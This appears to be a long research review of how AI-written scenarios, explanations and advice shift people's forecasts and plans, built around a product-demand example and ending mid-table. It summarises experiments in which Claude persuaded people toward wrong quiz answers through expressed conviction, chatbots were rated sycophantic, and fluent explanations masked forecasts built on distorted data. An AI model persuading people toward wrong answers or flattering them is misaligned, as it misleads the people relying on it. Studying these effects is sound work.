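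A group at the University of Würzburg in Germany has since separated the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. In earlier work, published in 2024, the group presented the same stories as written by AI or by a person. Readers were about 0.45 standard deviations less absorbed in the stories with the AI label, so a typical reader of a "human" story was more absorbed than about two-thirds of those who believed an AI had written it. The effect was smaller for science fiction.

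*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) compared stories actually written by people with stories actually written by ChatGPT. The researchers gave 100 prompts, such as a story about a creative saleswoman, to 100 students and to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. A further 380 people each read one story. Readers were less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories, apparently because these used fewer personal pronouns, but they found the two sets equally novel and entertaining. ChatGPT's stories also expressed more positive emotion, which is a small hint that a model's prose can tend towards optimism.

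GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a story about phone sales has no heroine to identify with. A label that makes a scenario less absorbing could also leave its effect on a forecast almost unchanged, because absorption explained very little of the persuasive advantage of stories in Oschatz and Marker's analysis. The extra counterarguments that Chu and Liu found seem more likely to weaken that effect, since a reader who argues with the supplier story may ask how often suppliers stop delivering.

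A manager who asks an AI for a scenario knows that an AI wrote it. The AI label is more likely to disappear later, when the manager pastes the scenario into a presentation. The board then reads it as the view of the manager or the planning team, and may challenge it less than if it were labeled as AI-written.

### AI persuaders and human persuaders

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 7 studies with 17,422 participants that directly compared AI with people and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). This suggests that readers don't discount everything an AI writes. The interval rules out a large average advantage for either side, but the individual studies disagreed more than chance would explain.

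When Hölbling and colleagues looked at model, topic and format together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages. That would matter here, since a requested scenario is usually a single message, at least at first. But their analysis used five factors to explain only 12 results, and they warn that it may fit the noise. Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

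Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave human persuaders a better chance against the AI by paying them to persuade. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions included trivia, tests of common illusions and at least three forecasts. A chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

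| Persuader's aim | Chose Claude's answer | Chose the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

These percentages don't measure weight of advice, because many people would have chosen the right answer anyway. The difference between Claude and the human persuaders is more useful, and it was about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. The researchers think Claude persuaded more people because it expressed more conviction.

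Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not fade. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people finding out that the AI was unreliable. A manager who reads a scenario every month may never get the feedback that protected the quiz takers, because an ordinary week of demand doesn't refute a story with no stated probability.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies when people change their minds. GPT-5 argued with participants about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and participants rated their agreement after each of its messages. Of the 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped, 44 barely moved. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then partly drifted back. As with advice in general, an average shift would describe few participants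 well. The study had no human persuader for comparison.

If readers of a gloomy story also react strongly at first and then partly recover, a manager who revises a forecast right after reading will do so when the story's influence is strongest. Waiting a day might help, although stories' persuasive effects lasted for weeks in Oschatz and Marker's analysis. Moore and colleagues also found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in their own small sample and in 750 earlier debates.

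### Why researchers find both aversion and appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from 2015 experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people across a range of estimation and forecasting tasks. Both findings have held up in some later studies but not in others.

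Whether people prefer advice from an AI or a human depends partly on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than people and saw no need for advice tailored to the individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, which helps explain why aversion to AI is so easy to find.

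Results also often differ depending on whether a study asks people what they think of an adviser, lets them choose one, or records how far they revise an estimate. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found more appreciation in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis with a similar pattern. People rated AI and human advice about equally when they only had to judge it, but preferred human advice when they had to act on it.

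In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The three groups' donations did not differ. How much to give is partly a matter of values, so advice may influence that decision less than it would a demand forecast.

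In forecasting, too, people prefer some advisers without giving their advice more weight. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people making geopolitical forecasts tended to choose advice that combined human and algorithmic input when it was available. But the source they chose made no difference to how they revised their forecasts, and having the combined advice available did not make them more accurate. Charging for advice made people more selective about asking for it, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask. An assistant that writes two scenarios in seconds, at no extra charge, removes that reason to be selective.

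Even opinions don't all favour AI. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 measures, including readability. They also thought the AI advice more likely to mislead someone who knew little about finance. A third possible reason for the mixed results is that "human" can mean an expert, a stranger or a friend. Bailey and colleagues found that describing an adviser as good or poor moved the average weight between 0.32 and 0.48. An AI label may also act as a hint about quality, which each reader interprets from experience.

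On this account, one manager could show both responses to a single reply about Product K. People expect computers to handle demand figures well, so the manager might readily accept the assistant's baseline of 122. Whether a particular supplier will stop delivering depends on local knowledge, so the manager might trust a colleague in purchasing more on that question. This division would be sensible if the baseline were sound, but if the assistant had instead extended last week's fall and forecast 110, the manager would be placing the most trust in the part of the reply that was wrong.

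## Whether an AI's written explanation helps readers spot a wrong forecast

Researchers use "reliance" to mean how often people follow an AI's prediction, whether it is right or wrong. Reliance can rise without readers getting any better at telling good predictions from bad ones. For example, if an assistant's baseline of 122 units is sound but its forecast of 110 is wrong, a manager who accepts both relies on the assistant more than one who accepts only the baseline, but uses it less well.

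Suppose an assistant predicts each month whether demand for Product K will beat the plan, and is right 70% of the time. The manager goes along with 80% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones, and otherwise bets on the opposite. The manager is then correct in

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.56 + 0.12 = 68% of months.

Now the assistant adds a convincing paragraph to every prediction, and the manager follows 90% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. The total rises to 0.63 + 0.09 = 72%, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points. The gain comes entirely from the manager deferring more often to an assistant that is usually right. If the assistant were usually wrong, adding the paragraphs would lower the total.

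### A bare prediction against a prediction with an argument

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's written explanation helps people spot a wrong prediction. They recruited 320 people online. Half judged from a short table of facts whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. The other half judged whether someone in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, a threshold the researchers adjusted for inflation. GPT-4o predicted the outcome of every case, and was right about 68% of the time for students and between 72% and 76% for incomes.

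A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it by GPT-4o, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. After six practice rounds, each person made 20 judgments, rated their confidence in each, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four versions, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would lower it and raise reliance. Reliance rose with the neutral explanation, and perhaps with the persuasive one, but tapered off when the text became extreme. The type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in reliance. Explanations made no clear difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

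In an unplanned analysis, the researchers separated GPT-4o's right predictions from its wrong ones. People in every condition had some ability to tell them apart, following the right ones more often, and they did this best when they saw the prediction alone. Much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups was on wrong predictions.

That split helps to explain the flat accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises reliance by 5 points on right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy should rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. For accuracy to stay level, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. A two-point gain is about the size of the noise between groups of 80 people, so the experiment can't distinguish between these cases. It is decent evidence that any benefit from explanations is small, but weaker evidence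 that there is none.

Two smaller signs point against persuasive text. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down. Fewer people also outperformed the AI with either persuasive version (about 23%) than with a neutral explanation or none (about 31%), although that difference could be due to chance. The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the researchers ran the same prompts on newer models, found similar text and accuracy, and saw no reason to expect a different result.

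### When readers can check the argument

Participants in that experiment could use common sense about students and incomes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Readers could follow these problems but probably not solve them. The researchers recruited 25 high-school graduates for each of five versions of the text. Each person judged eight of an AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

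| What readers saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade readers without informing them, and that only the two-sided version improves judgment. But in their data, every kind of text widened the gap, and the model's full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. The two-sided version stands out because readers accepted the fewest wrong answers with it, but each percentage of wrong answers accepted is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily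 be chance.

The two-sided text is the closest thing here to a pair of scenarios. It did better than Palta and colleagues' arguments for and against answers to everyday questions, which made right answers harder to tell from wrong ones. Their raters already had good common sense about bedrooms and radios, so the arguments could make their judgments worse, whereas the exam readers began close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

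Readers were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other version. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% of them correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations helped far more, using questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and answered correctly on 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. With an explanation written by a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people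 did worse than the AI without explanations and better than it with them.

The most likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Readers can't check a forecast of next week's demand that way. A manager can check whether a supplier dispute the assistant mentions is in the company's files, but not whether customers will hear about it and put off buying. Even on the LSAT, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

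### Explanations of energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of actual forecasts, but used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers instead of people. The same two models had written the explanations.

The forecasts came from a conventional statistical model that predicted one household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, the researchers calculated how far each input had pushed the forecast up or down, and the language models turned those figures into up to 200 words of prose. The AI readers then did five tasks with or without the prose, usually with the figures. The table splits the fifth task in two because only half of its forecasts were sound.

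| Task | Correct without prose (%) | Correct with prose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same, in a test that included misplaced explanations | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict how the forecast would move if the inputs changed | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Judge the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise a sound forecast | 95.0 | 98.3 |
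| Recognise a forecast built on distorted data | 30.0 | 15.0 |

The differences in the first four rows could all be due to chance. The prose may still have modest benefits, since three of the four differences favour it and 60 weeks is a small sample.

As a placebo, Lukassen and colleagues attached a fluent explanation written for one week to a different week, so that its content was real but irrelevant. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues of how people respond to a justification that contains no information. The AI readers' accuracy with the misplaced explanations was 45.8%, about the same as with the right explanation or with none. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one.

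The researchers think readers gained confidence from the presence of text rather than its content. The results fit this interpretation, but the increases in confidence were tiny, and the increase for the misplaced text was of borderline statistical significance.

The result for distorted data is stronger. The researchers changed the past consumption figures so that cold weeks looked low and warm weeks looked high, then ran the forecasting model again. The new forecasts followed from the false figures and had little to do with the household's actual consumption. The AI readers called 70% of these forecasts reliable without a written explanation and 85% with one. Their approval of the sound forecasts rose only slightly, so the gap between the two approval rates shrank from 25 points to about 13.

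The writers of the explanations had read enough to know that French homes use more power in winter, but they described how the low figures led to a low forecast without mentioning anything odd. Something similar could happen with Product K if a clerk typed 99 for last week's demand instead of 129. An assistant could explain that its forecast is lower because demand has just slipped. That would describe the calculation accurately, but it would make the typing error harder to notice.

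Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be fooled more than the models were, because people are more easily swayed by fluent text. That is a guess, and a manager who remembers last week might be fooled less. The experiment is direct evidence about companies that have one AI check another's forecasts, but only weak evidence about human readers.

### Feeling better informed

There is better evidence on how extra material affects people's sense of being informed. In *Information Illusion*, a study that did not involve AI, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) had 196 business students predict the prices of three stocks three months ahead, in a contest with small cash prizes. For one stock, the students saw only a price chart and past returns. For another, they also saw figures such as book value and profit. For the third, they saw all of this plus details such as the number of employees, the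 location of the headquarters and a standard reminder that share prices can depend on demand.

The students rated, from 0 to 10, how far they had all the relevant information. Their average was 4.04 with the least material, 5.19 with more and 5.71 with the most. Neither their forecasts nor their accuracy changed systematically. The stock with the least material always came first and was the same for everyone, so part of the rise from 4.04 to 5.19 may have another cause. The researchers varied the order and price trend of the other two stocks, so the rise from 5.19 to 5.71 is less likely to have another cause.

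These students felt better informed with more material, but they were no surer of their forecasts. The ranges they gave implied about the same risk for each stock, and they expected to win slightly less money, though still more than four times the average prize. Paired scenarios, by contrast, sometimes raised confidence. A long reply may harm a manager less by narrowing the forecast range than by ending the search for more useful information.

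Reading an AI's explanation can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its original answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

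Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers could tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants read a model's answer to a quiz or exam question, with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. On the exam questions, they mostly overestimated this probability. The researchers also recorded the model's internal probability that its answer was correct, which users never see. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 59% to 60% for the readers' estimates and 50% for guessing.

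The models carried useful information about their own reliability, but most of it did not reach readers through the explanations. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident after reading around 100 words than around 30, and least confident after a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long superseded. Newer models are right more often, so high confidence in them is more justified on average, but greater accuracy does not by itself help readers find the remaining errors.

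People can also miss what an AI's advice leaves out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In their second experiment, they gave some of the 300 participants, chosen at random, a GPT-4 plan with three important steps secretly removed. These participants wrote fuller plans than people working alone, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5%. But they included only 17.9% of the removed steps, compared with 24.7% for people working alone.

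Reading the plan raised people's confidence in the AI's information, even though the plan omitted those steps. Colombatto and colleagues also report that it raised people's confidence in themselves. The evidence for that is weaker, because the two groups ended up equally confident in themselves on average and differed in how closely people's final confidence followed their initial confidence. For Product K, the omissions matter more. A manager who reads a gloomy story about the supplier may be less likely to think of a rival's new phone than one who starts without a story.

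### What written reasons reveal about a forecaster's skill

The reasons people write to justify their own forecasts contain information about how accurate those forecasts are. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each forecast came with a rationale, typically about 35 words long. GPT-4o scored every rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics on past cases, relying on gut feeling or expressing extreme confidence. The researchers combined these scores into one number and compared it with the forecasts' accuracy.

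The correlation between a rationale's score and forecast accuracy was 0.19 for a single forecast and 0.51 for a forecaster's average over at least ten questions in a season. The single-forecast figure is low partly because of luck, since an event with a true probability of 10% still happens one time in ten. The score identified weak forecasts much better than excellent ones. Forecasts with rationales in the lowest-scoring ninth were much less accurate than the crowd's. Accuracy improved quickly with score up to about the bottom third of rationales and hardly at all after that.

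People had more trouble extracting this information. Other forecasters in the tournament, who had already worked on the same questions, rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the AI's score on the same texts. They tended to rate longer rationales higher (a correlation of 0.62), though length had almost no correlation with accuracy. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast after the researchers accounted for the other patterns.

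The raters did better in a second dataset, from a forecasting experiment with questions that resolved in summer 2025. Their ratings of how helpful a rationale was had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly higher than the AI score's 0.16. The AI score was again better for judging forecasters over many questions, with a correlation of 0.46 against the raters' 0.33. The human ratings were averaged over at least three raters, and individual raters in the tournament often disagreed, so a manager reading alone would probably do worse.

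This is good evidence that readers should not ignore reasons altogether, but it applies poorly to scenarios that a user asks an AI to write. A forecaster who hasn't looked at past cases tends to write a rationale that doesn't mention them, so readers can spot the weakness. Readers can learn much less from a requested story, because an assistant would write it whether or not demand was about to fall.

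A track record, when one exists, is still a better guide than a written explanation. Among forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons, accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the scores of their written reasons. A manager who has saved the assistant's past forecasts for Product K can compare them with actual sales.

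## From changed forecasts to changed plans

A manager may revise a forecast after reading a story without changing their plans. Whether the plans change depends partly on how the manager uses the forecast. If they order as many units of Product K as the forecast predicts, any error in the forecast becomes an equal error in the order. The Bilkent students were roughly in this position, and their production plans got worse along with their forecasts.

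Other decisions have a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standby contract with a second supplier costs $5,000 and that a stoppage without one would cost $40,000. The contract is worth buying if

chance of a stoppage × 40,000 > 5,000,

which means a chance above 12.5%. A gloomy story that raises the manager's estimate from 5% to 10% leaves this decision alone, while one that raises it from 10% to 15% reverses it. A researcher who recorded only the decisions would find no effect in the first case and a complete reversal in the second, although both stories moved the estimate by five points.

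### Worst cases for one's own deadlines

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. Participants based their predictions on a plan for the task instead of on how long similar tasks had taken, and explained away past experiences that should have made them more cautious. According to *Backward planning*, people also imagine idealised scenarios that leave out minor details, and they concentrate on what could go right because they plan to succeed.

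In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested whether pessimistic scenarios correct optimistic forecasts, using stories that university students wrote themselves. In the first of five experiments, 78 students each picked an assignment due within three weeks and described how they would complete it, as a best case, a worst case or a realistic account. They said when they would finish if the story came true, and then when they actually expected to finish. The researchers phoned them after the deadline to find out what had happened. The figures below are average days before the deadline, so a negative number means a late finish.

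| Story the student wrote | Finish if the story came true | Real prediction | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Best case | 2.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Worst case | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The students' real predictions did not differ reliably, even between those who had just written worst cases, with nearly six problems each on average, and everyone else. Two-thirds of all the students finished later than they had predicted. None expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did. The students' "realistic" stories mentioned about one problem for every two students, and independent raters found them much closer to best cases than to worst cases.

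In the second experiment, 107 students wrote three different stories in turn, with no instruction about how hopeful to be. The later stories were gloomier, but only the first predicted the students' final answers. Students therefore seem to have disregarded gloomier stories even when they weren't asked for an explicit worst case, which they might have found too extreme to believe. In the third experiment, students wrote a best case and a worst case in either order, and a comparison group wrote neither. Final predictions followed the best case and not the worst, whichever came first. On average, the worst cases had students finishing 0.4 days before the deadline and the best cases 3.0 days before it. Students actually finished an average of 0.7 days before it.

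Each group in the third experiment had only about 33 students, and their predictions varied widely. Those who wrote the worst case first predicted finishing 1.2 days early, compared with 2.0 days for students who wrote no stories, so the experiment could have missed a real shift of most of a day. Newby-Clark and colleagues reply that later experiments of similar size did detect effects, though the clearest of those effects was much larger. Thinking about obstacles might also have helped students avoid some, but those who wrote worst cases didn't finish any sooner.

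This is hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which imagining an outcome made it seem more likely. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that students wanted to finish early and believed they could get around any obstacle, for example by borrowing a friend's computer if their own failed. The students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning an election had no such control over the result.

### The same stories in someone else's hands

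The last two experiments used one set of stories to compare people's predictions about themselves with predictions about others. About five weeks before Canada's tax deadline, 98 students wrote a story about filing their own return. The researchers asked each student for either an optimistic story, in which they filed 28 days early, or a pessimistic one, in which they filed on the last day. The story also had to be either plausible or implausible. Another 98 students then each read one of the stories and predicted when its writer had actually filed. The table gives the average predictions in days before the deadline.

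| Who predicted | Optimistic, plausible | Optimistic, implausible | Pessimistic, plausible | Pessimistic, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 19.5 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| A reader | 24.3 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

The filing dates in the optimistic and pessimistic stories were 28 days apart. Readers' predictions differed by about 15 days, or 54% of that gap, while the writers' own predictions differed by less than one day. Following the stories did not make readers more accurate. Readers of optimistic stories predicted filing 20.4 days before the deadline, but the writers filed 10.9 days before it. Readers of pessimistic stories predicted 6.1 days, but the writers filed 13.4 days before the deadline.

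The readers had also seen the writers' instructions, so they knew that the researchers had asked for a hopeful or a gloomy story. The story's direction was therefore almost no guide to when the writer would file, but they still followed it. They had little other information, which may have made the story more influential than it would be beside 20 weeks of sales figures. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that people give weight to a scenario they know someone wrote to order.

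The writers differed from the readers in three ways: the tax return was their own, they knew more about their own affairs, and they had written the story themselves. A manager who asks an assistant for a worst case about the manager's own project is like the writers in having a personal stake, but like the readers in not having written the story. None of the five experiments tested that combination. Newby-Clark and colleagues suspect that people find their own stories more relevant than ones they are given, so the manager might give the assistant's worst case even less weight than the writers gave theirs. The manager's boss, reading the same page, is in the readers' position and may take it much more seriously.

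### Choosing a strategy with scenarios or forecasts

Worst cases had more influence in a study of fisheries management. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy that balanced several objectives under great uncertainty. The researchers assigned each participant a version of a computer tool for exploring the options, which displayed either scenarios or forecasts. Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, described the design in a talk that Maven's Notebook covered in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Of 79 possible combinations of policies, the researchers had identified 18 as having a relatively high expected value. Five of these were also robust, meaning that they performed well across a wide range of futures.

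Both groups explored the options in much the same way and found strategies with a high expected value equally often. The scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. The forecast group was more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. Only the forecast version gave probabilities, and they didn't appear to help.

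An example with Product K shows how a scenario can improve a plan without changing the forecast. Suppose relying on one supplier earns 100 in a normal quarter and 20 if deliveries stop, while keeping a backup earns 92 and 84. With a 10% chance of a stoppage, the expected earnings are

one supplier: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92
with a backup: 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 84 = 91.2.

The two plans are almost equal on average, so a forecast gives the manager little reason to prefer either. A story about the stoppage draws attention to the difference between 20 and 84, and many managers would reasonably give up 0.8 of expected earnings to avoid the bad outcome. If the chance of a stoppage were 1%, though, the single supplier would earn 99.2 on average and the backup plan 91.9. The same story would favor the backup just as strongly, but choosing it would mean giving up nine times as much in expected earnings.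 Parker warned that scenarios can make the futures they describe seem equally likely when they are not.

Experienced planners also moved towards caution after working with scenarios. In a third workshop run by Phadnis and colleagues, at a US federal transport agency, 27 experts recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ocean ports and border crossings. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to allocate money to a type of infrastructure without naming projects. The experts chose the least flexible option in 65% of cases before the workshop and 50% after seeing several scenarios, while support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The workshop had no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of this shift came from the scenarios. The workshops also included a discussion of which investments would be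 useful in most futures and wasteful in none, which may have taught the experts to value flexibility. The experts were also only giving advice and would not have to answer for the results.

In both studies, people compared options with the scenarios in front of them and could see which option would do badly in a bad future. The students with assignments only had to name a date. When an assistant asks for "a worst case", the result is usually a story about what happens, with no comparison of what the manager could do about it.

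### Stories that moved feelings more than choices

Readers can act less directly on a story when it concerns policy. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) showed American parents two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. A control group read both as a formal report, a second group read them as a letter from a future stranger, and a third read them as a letter from their own child, personalised with the child's name, age, gender and location. GPT-4 wrote the letters, so the experiment is one of the few to test both a hopeful and a gloomy scenario written by an AI. Because the control group read about the same two futures, the experiment also tests the effect of the story form.

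The letters raised empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. Support for a package of climate policies, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell by 0.01 and 0.05 points, and the 95% intervals exclude a gain of more than about 0.2. The parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Donations were 3 and 4 percentage points higher after the letters, with intervals from −2 to about 10, so a modest effect on giving remains possible.

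Parents who felt more empathy supported the policies more, by about half a point for each point of empathy. If the empathy caused the extra support, the stranger's letter should have raised support by about a third of a point, but it did not raise it at all. Either the letters also reduced support in some other way, a possibility Powdthavee and colleagues raise, or the parents who felt more empathy already favoured the policies.

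The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's, on a scale from 1 to 7. The bad future seemed about as likely as before. This analysis wasn't part of the original plan, but it suggests that a vivid story doesn't always make its own ending more believable. Parents may have found the hopeful letter too good to be true.

The main results cover only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. This restriction was planned in advance, but it left 659 parents in the report group and only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. Parents who gave up on the letters may have differed from those who stayed, so the comparison is no longer fully randomized.

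The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people's views change more when a threat is closer. In March 2024, they told some of 2,440 US adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and told others nothing about timing. Their abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Taken together, the three versions slightly increased worry about unemployment but did not change policy views.

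UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found a distant date more credible. The article opens with the claim that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which doesn't fit that result or the abstract. The vignettes resemble a requested scenario only loosely, because they gave a dated expert forecast and were not presented as AI-written. But the study varied only how soon the threat would arrive, and that made little difference.

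### Being predicted by an AI

In another set of experiments, people changed their choices without reading a story. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Each participant could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the person would take both. The participants didn't know the prediction, but they knew that it had already determined what was in Box B and that their choice couldn't change it. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

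In the first study, 41% of people gave up a guaranteed dollar when an AI supposedly decided what was in Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided. In the second, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15% with a random device. The AI was fake and made no predictions. The effect on average earnings depends on what the AI "predicts". If it always fills Box B, taking both boxes pays $4 and taking only Box B pays $3, so the observed choices reduce average earnings by 10.7%. If it always leaves Box B empty, taking both boxes pays $1 and taking only Box B pays nothing, so the reduction is 42.9%.

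Leaving the dollar can make sense to someone who treats their own choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, that person expects 3q dollars from taking one box and 4 − 3q from taking both, so one box looks better only if q is above two-thirds. People in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% to 63% on average, which makes one box worth about $1.88 and two boxes about $2.12. Some people no doubt thought the AI was more accurate than that, but those who took one box did not rate its accuracy reliably differently from those who took both. Belief in the AI's accuracy therefore explains only part of why people left the dollar.

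The third study moved to imagined situations, such as a job interview and a coupon for mobile data, and compared an AI's predictions with a human expert's. People gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with the AI's prediction and 36.6% with the expert's. The expert's predictions therefore influenced choices too, and more than the AI's did.

In the fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share leaving the dollar fell steadily, but 30.6% still left it in the last round and got nothing. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15% who left the dollar with a random device in the second study. The comparison is loose because those people played only once.

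These results are relevant to scenarios that describe the reader's own behaviour. If an assistant writes that the manager will "probably cut the order", some managers may treat this as information about what they will do. But in the box game the prediction decided the prize, so people had a reason to think about it. An assistant's story has no such effect on next week's demand. The title's claim about narrowing futures also goes beyond the evidence, because the studies recorded people's choices, reasons and beliefs about accuracy, but not which futures they considered.

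### Imagining the future with a chatbot

A manager can also develop the scenario with the assistant over a long conversation. *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight*, by Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni, reports a September 2023 experiment in which 252 professionals proposed ways to extend a start-up's new vacuum cleaner. Three of the four groups first imagined the company's next ten years, including its resources, likely problems, and changes in technology and politics. Of these three, one worked alone, one exchanged 5 to 15 messages with ChatGPT, and one exchanged at least 16. Three experts, whose ratings agreed closely, scored the proposals from 3 to 9 for business potential, originality and feasibility.

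| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| No look ahead, no ChatGPT | 5.10 |
| Look ahead, no ChatGPT | 6.25 |
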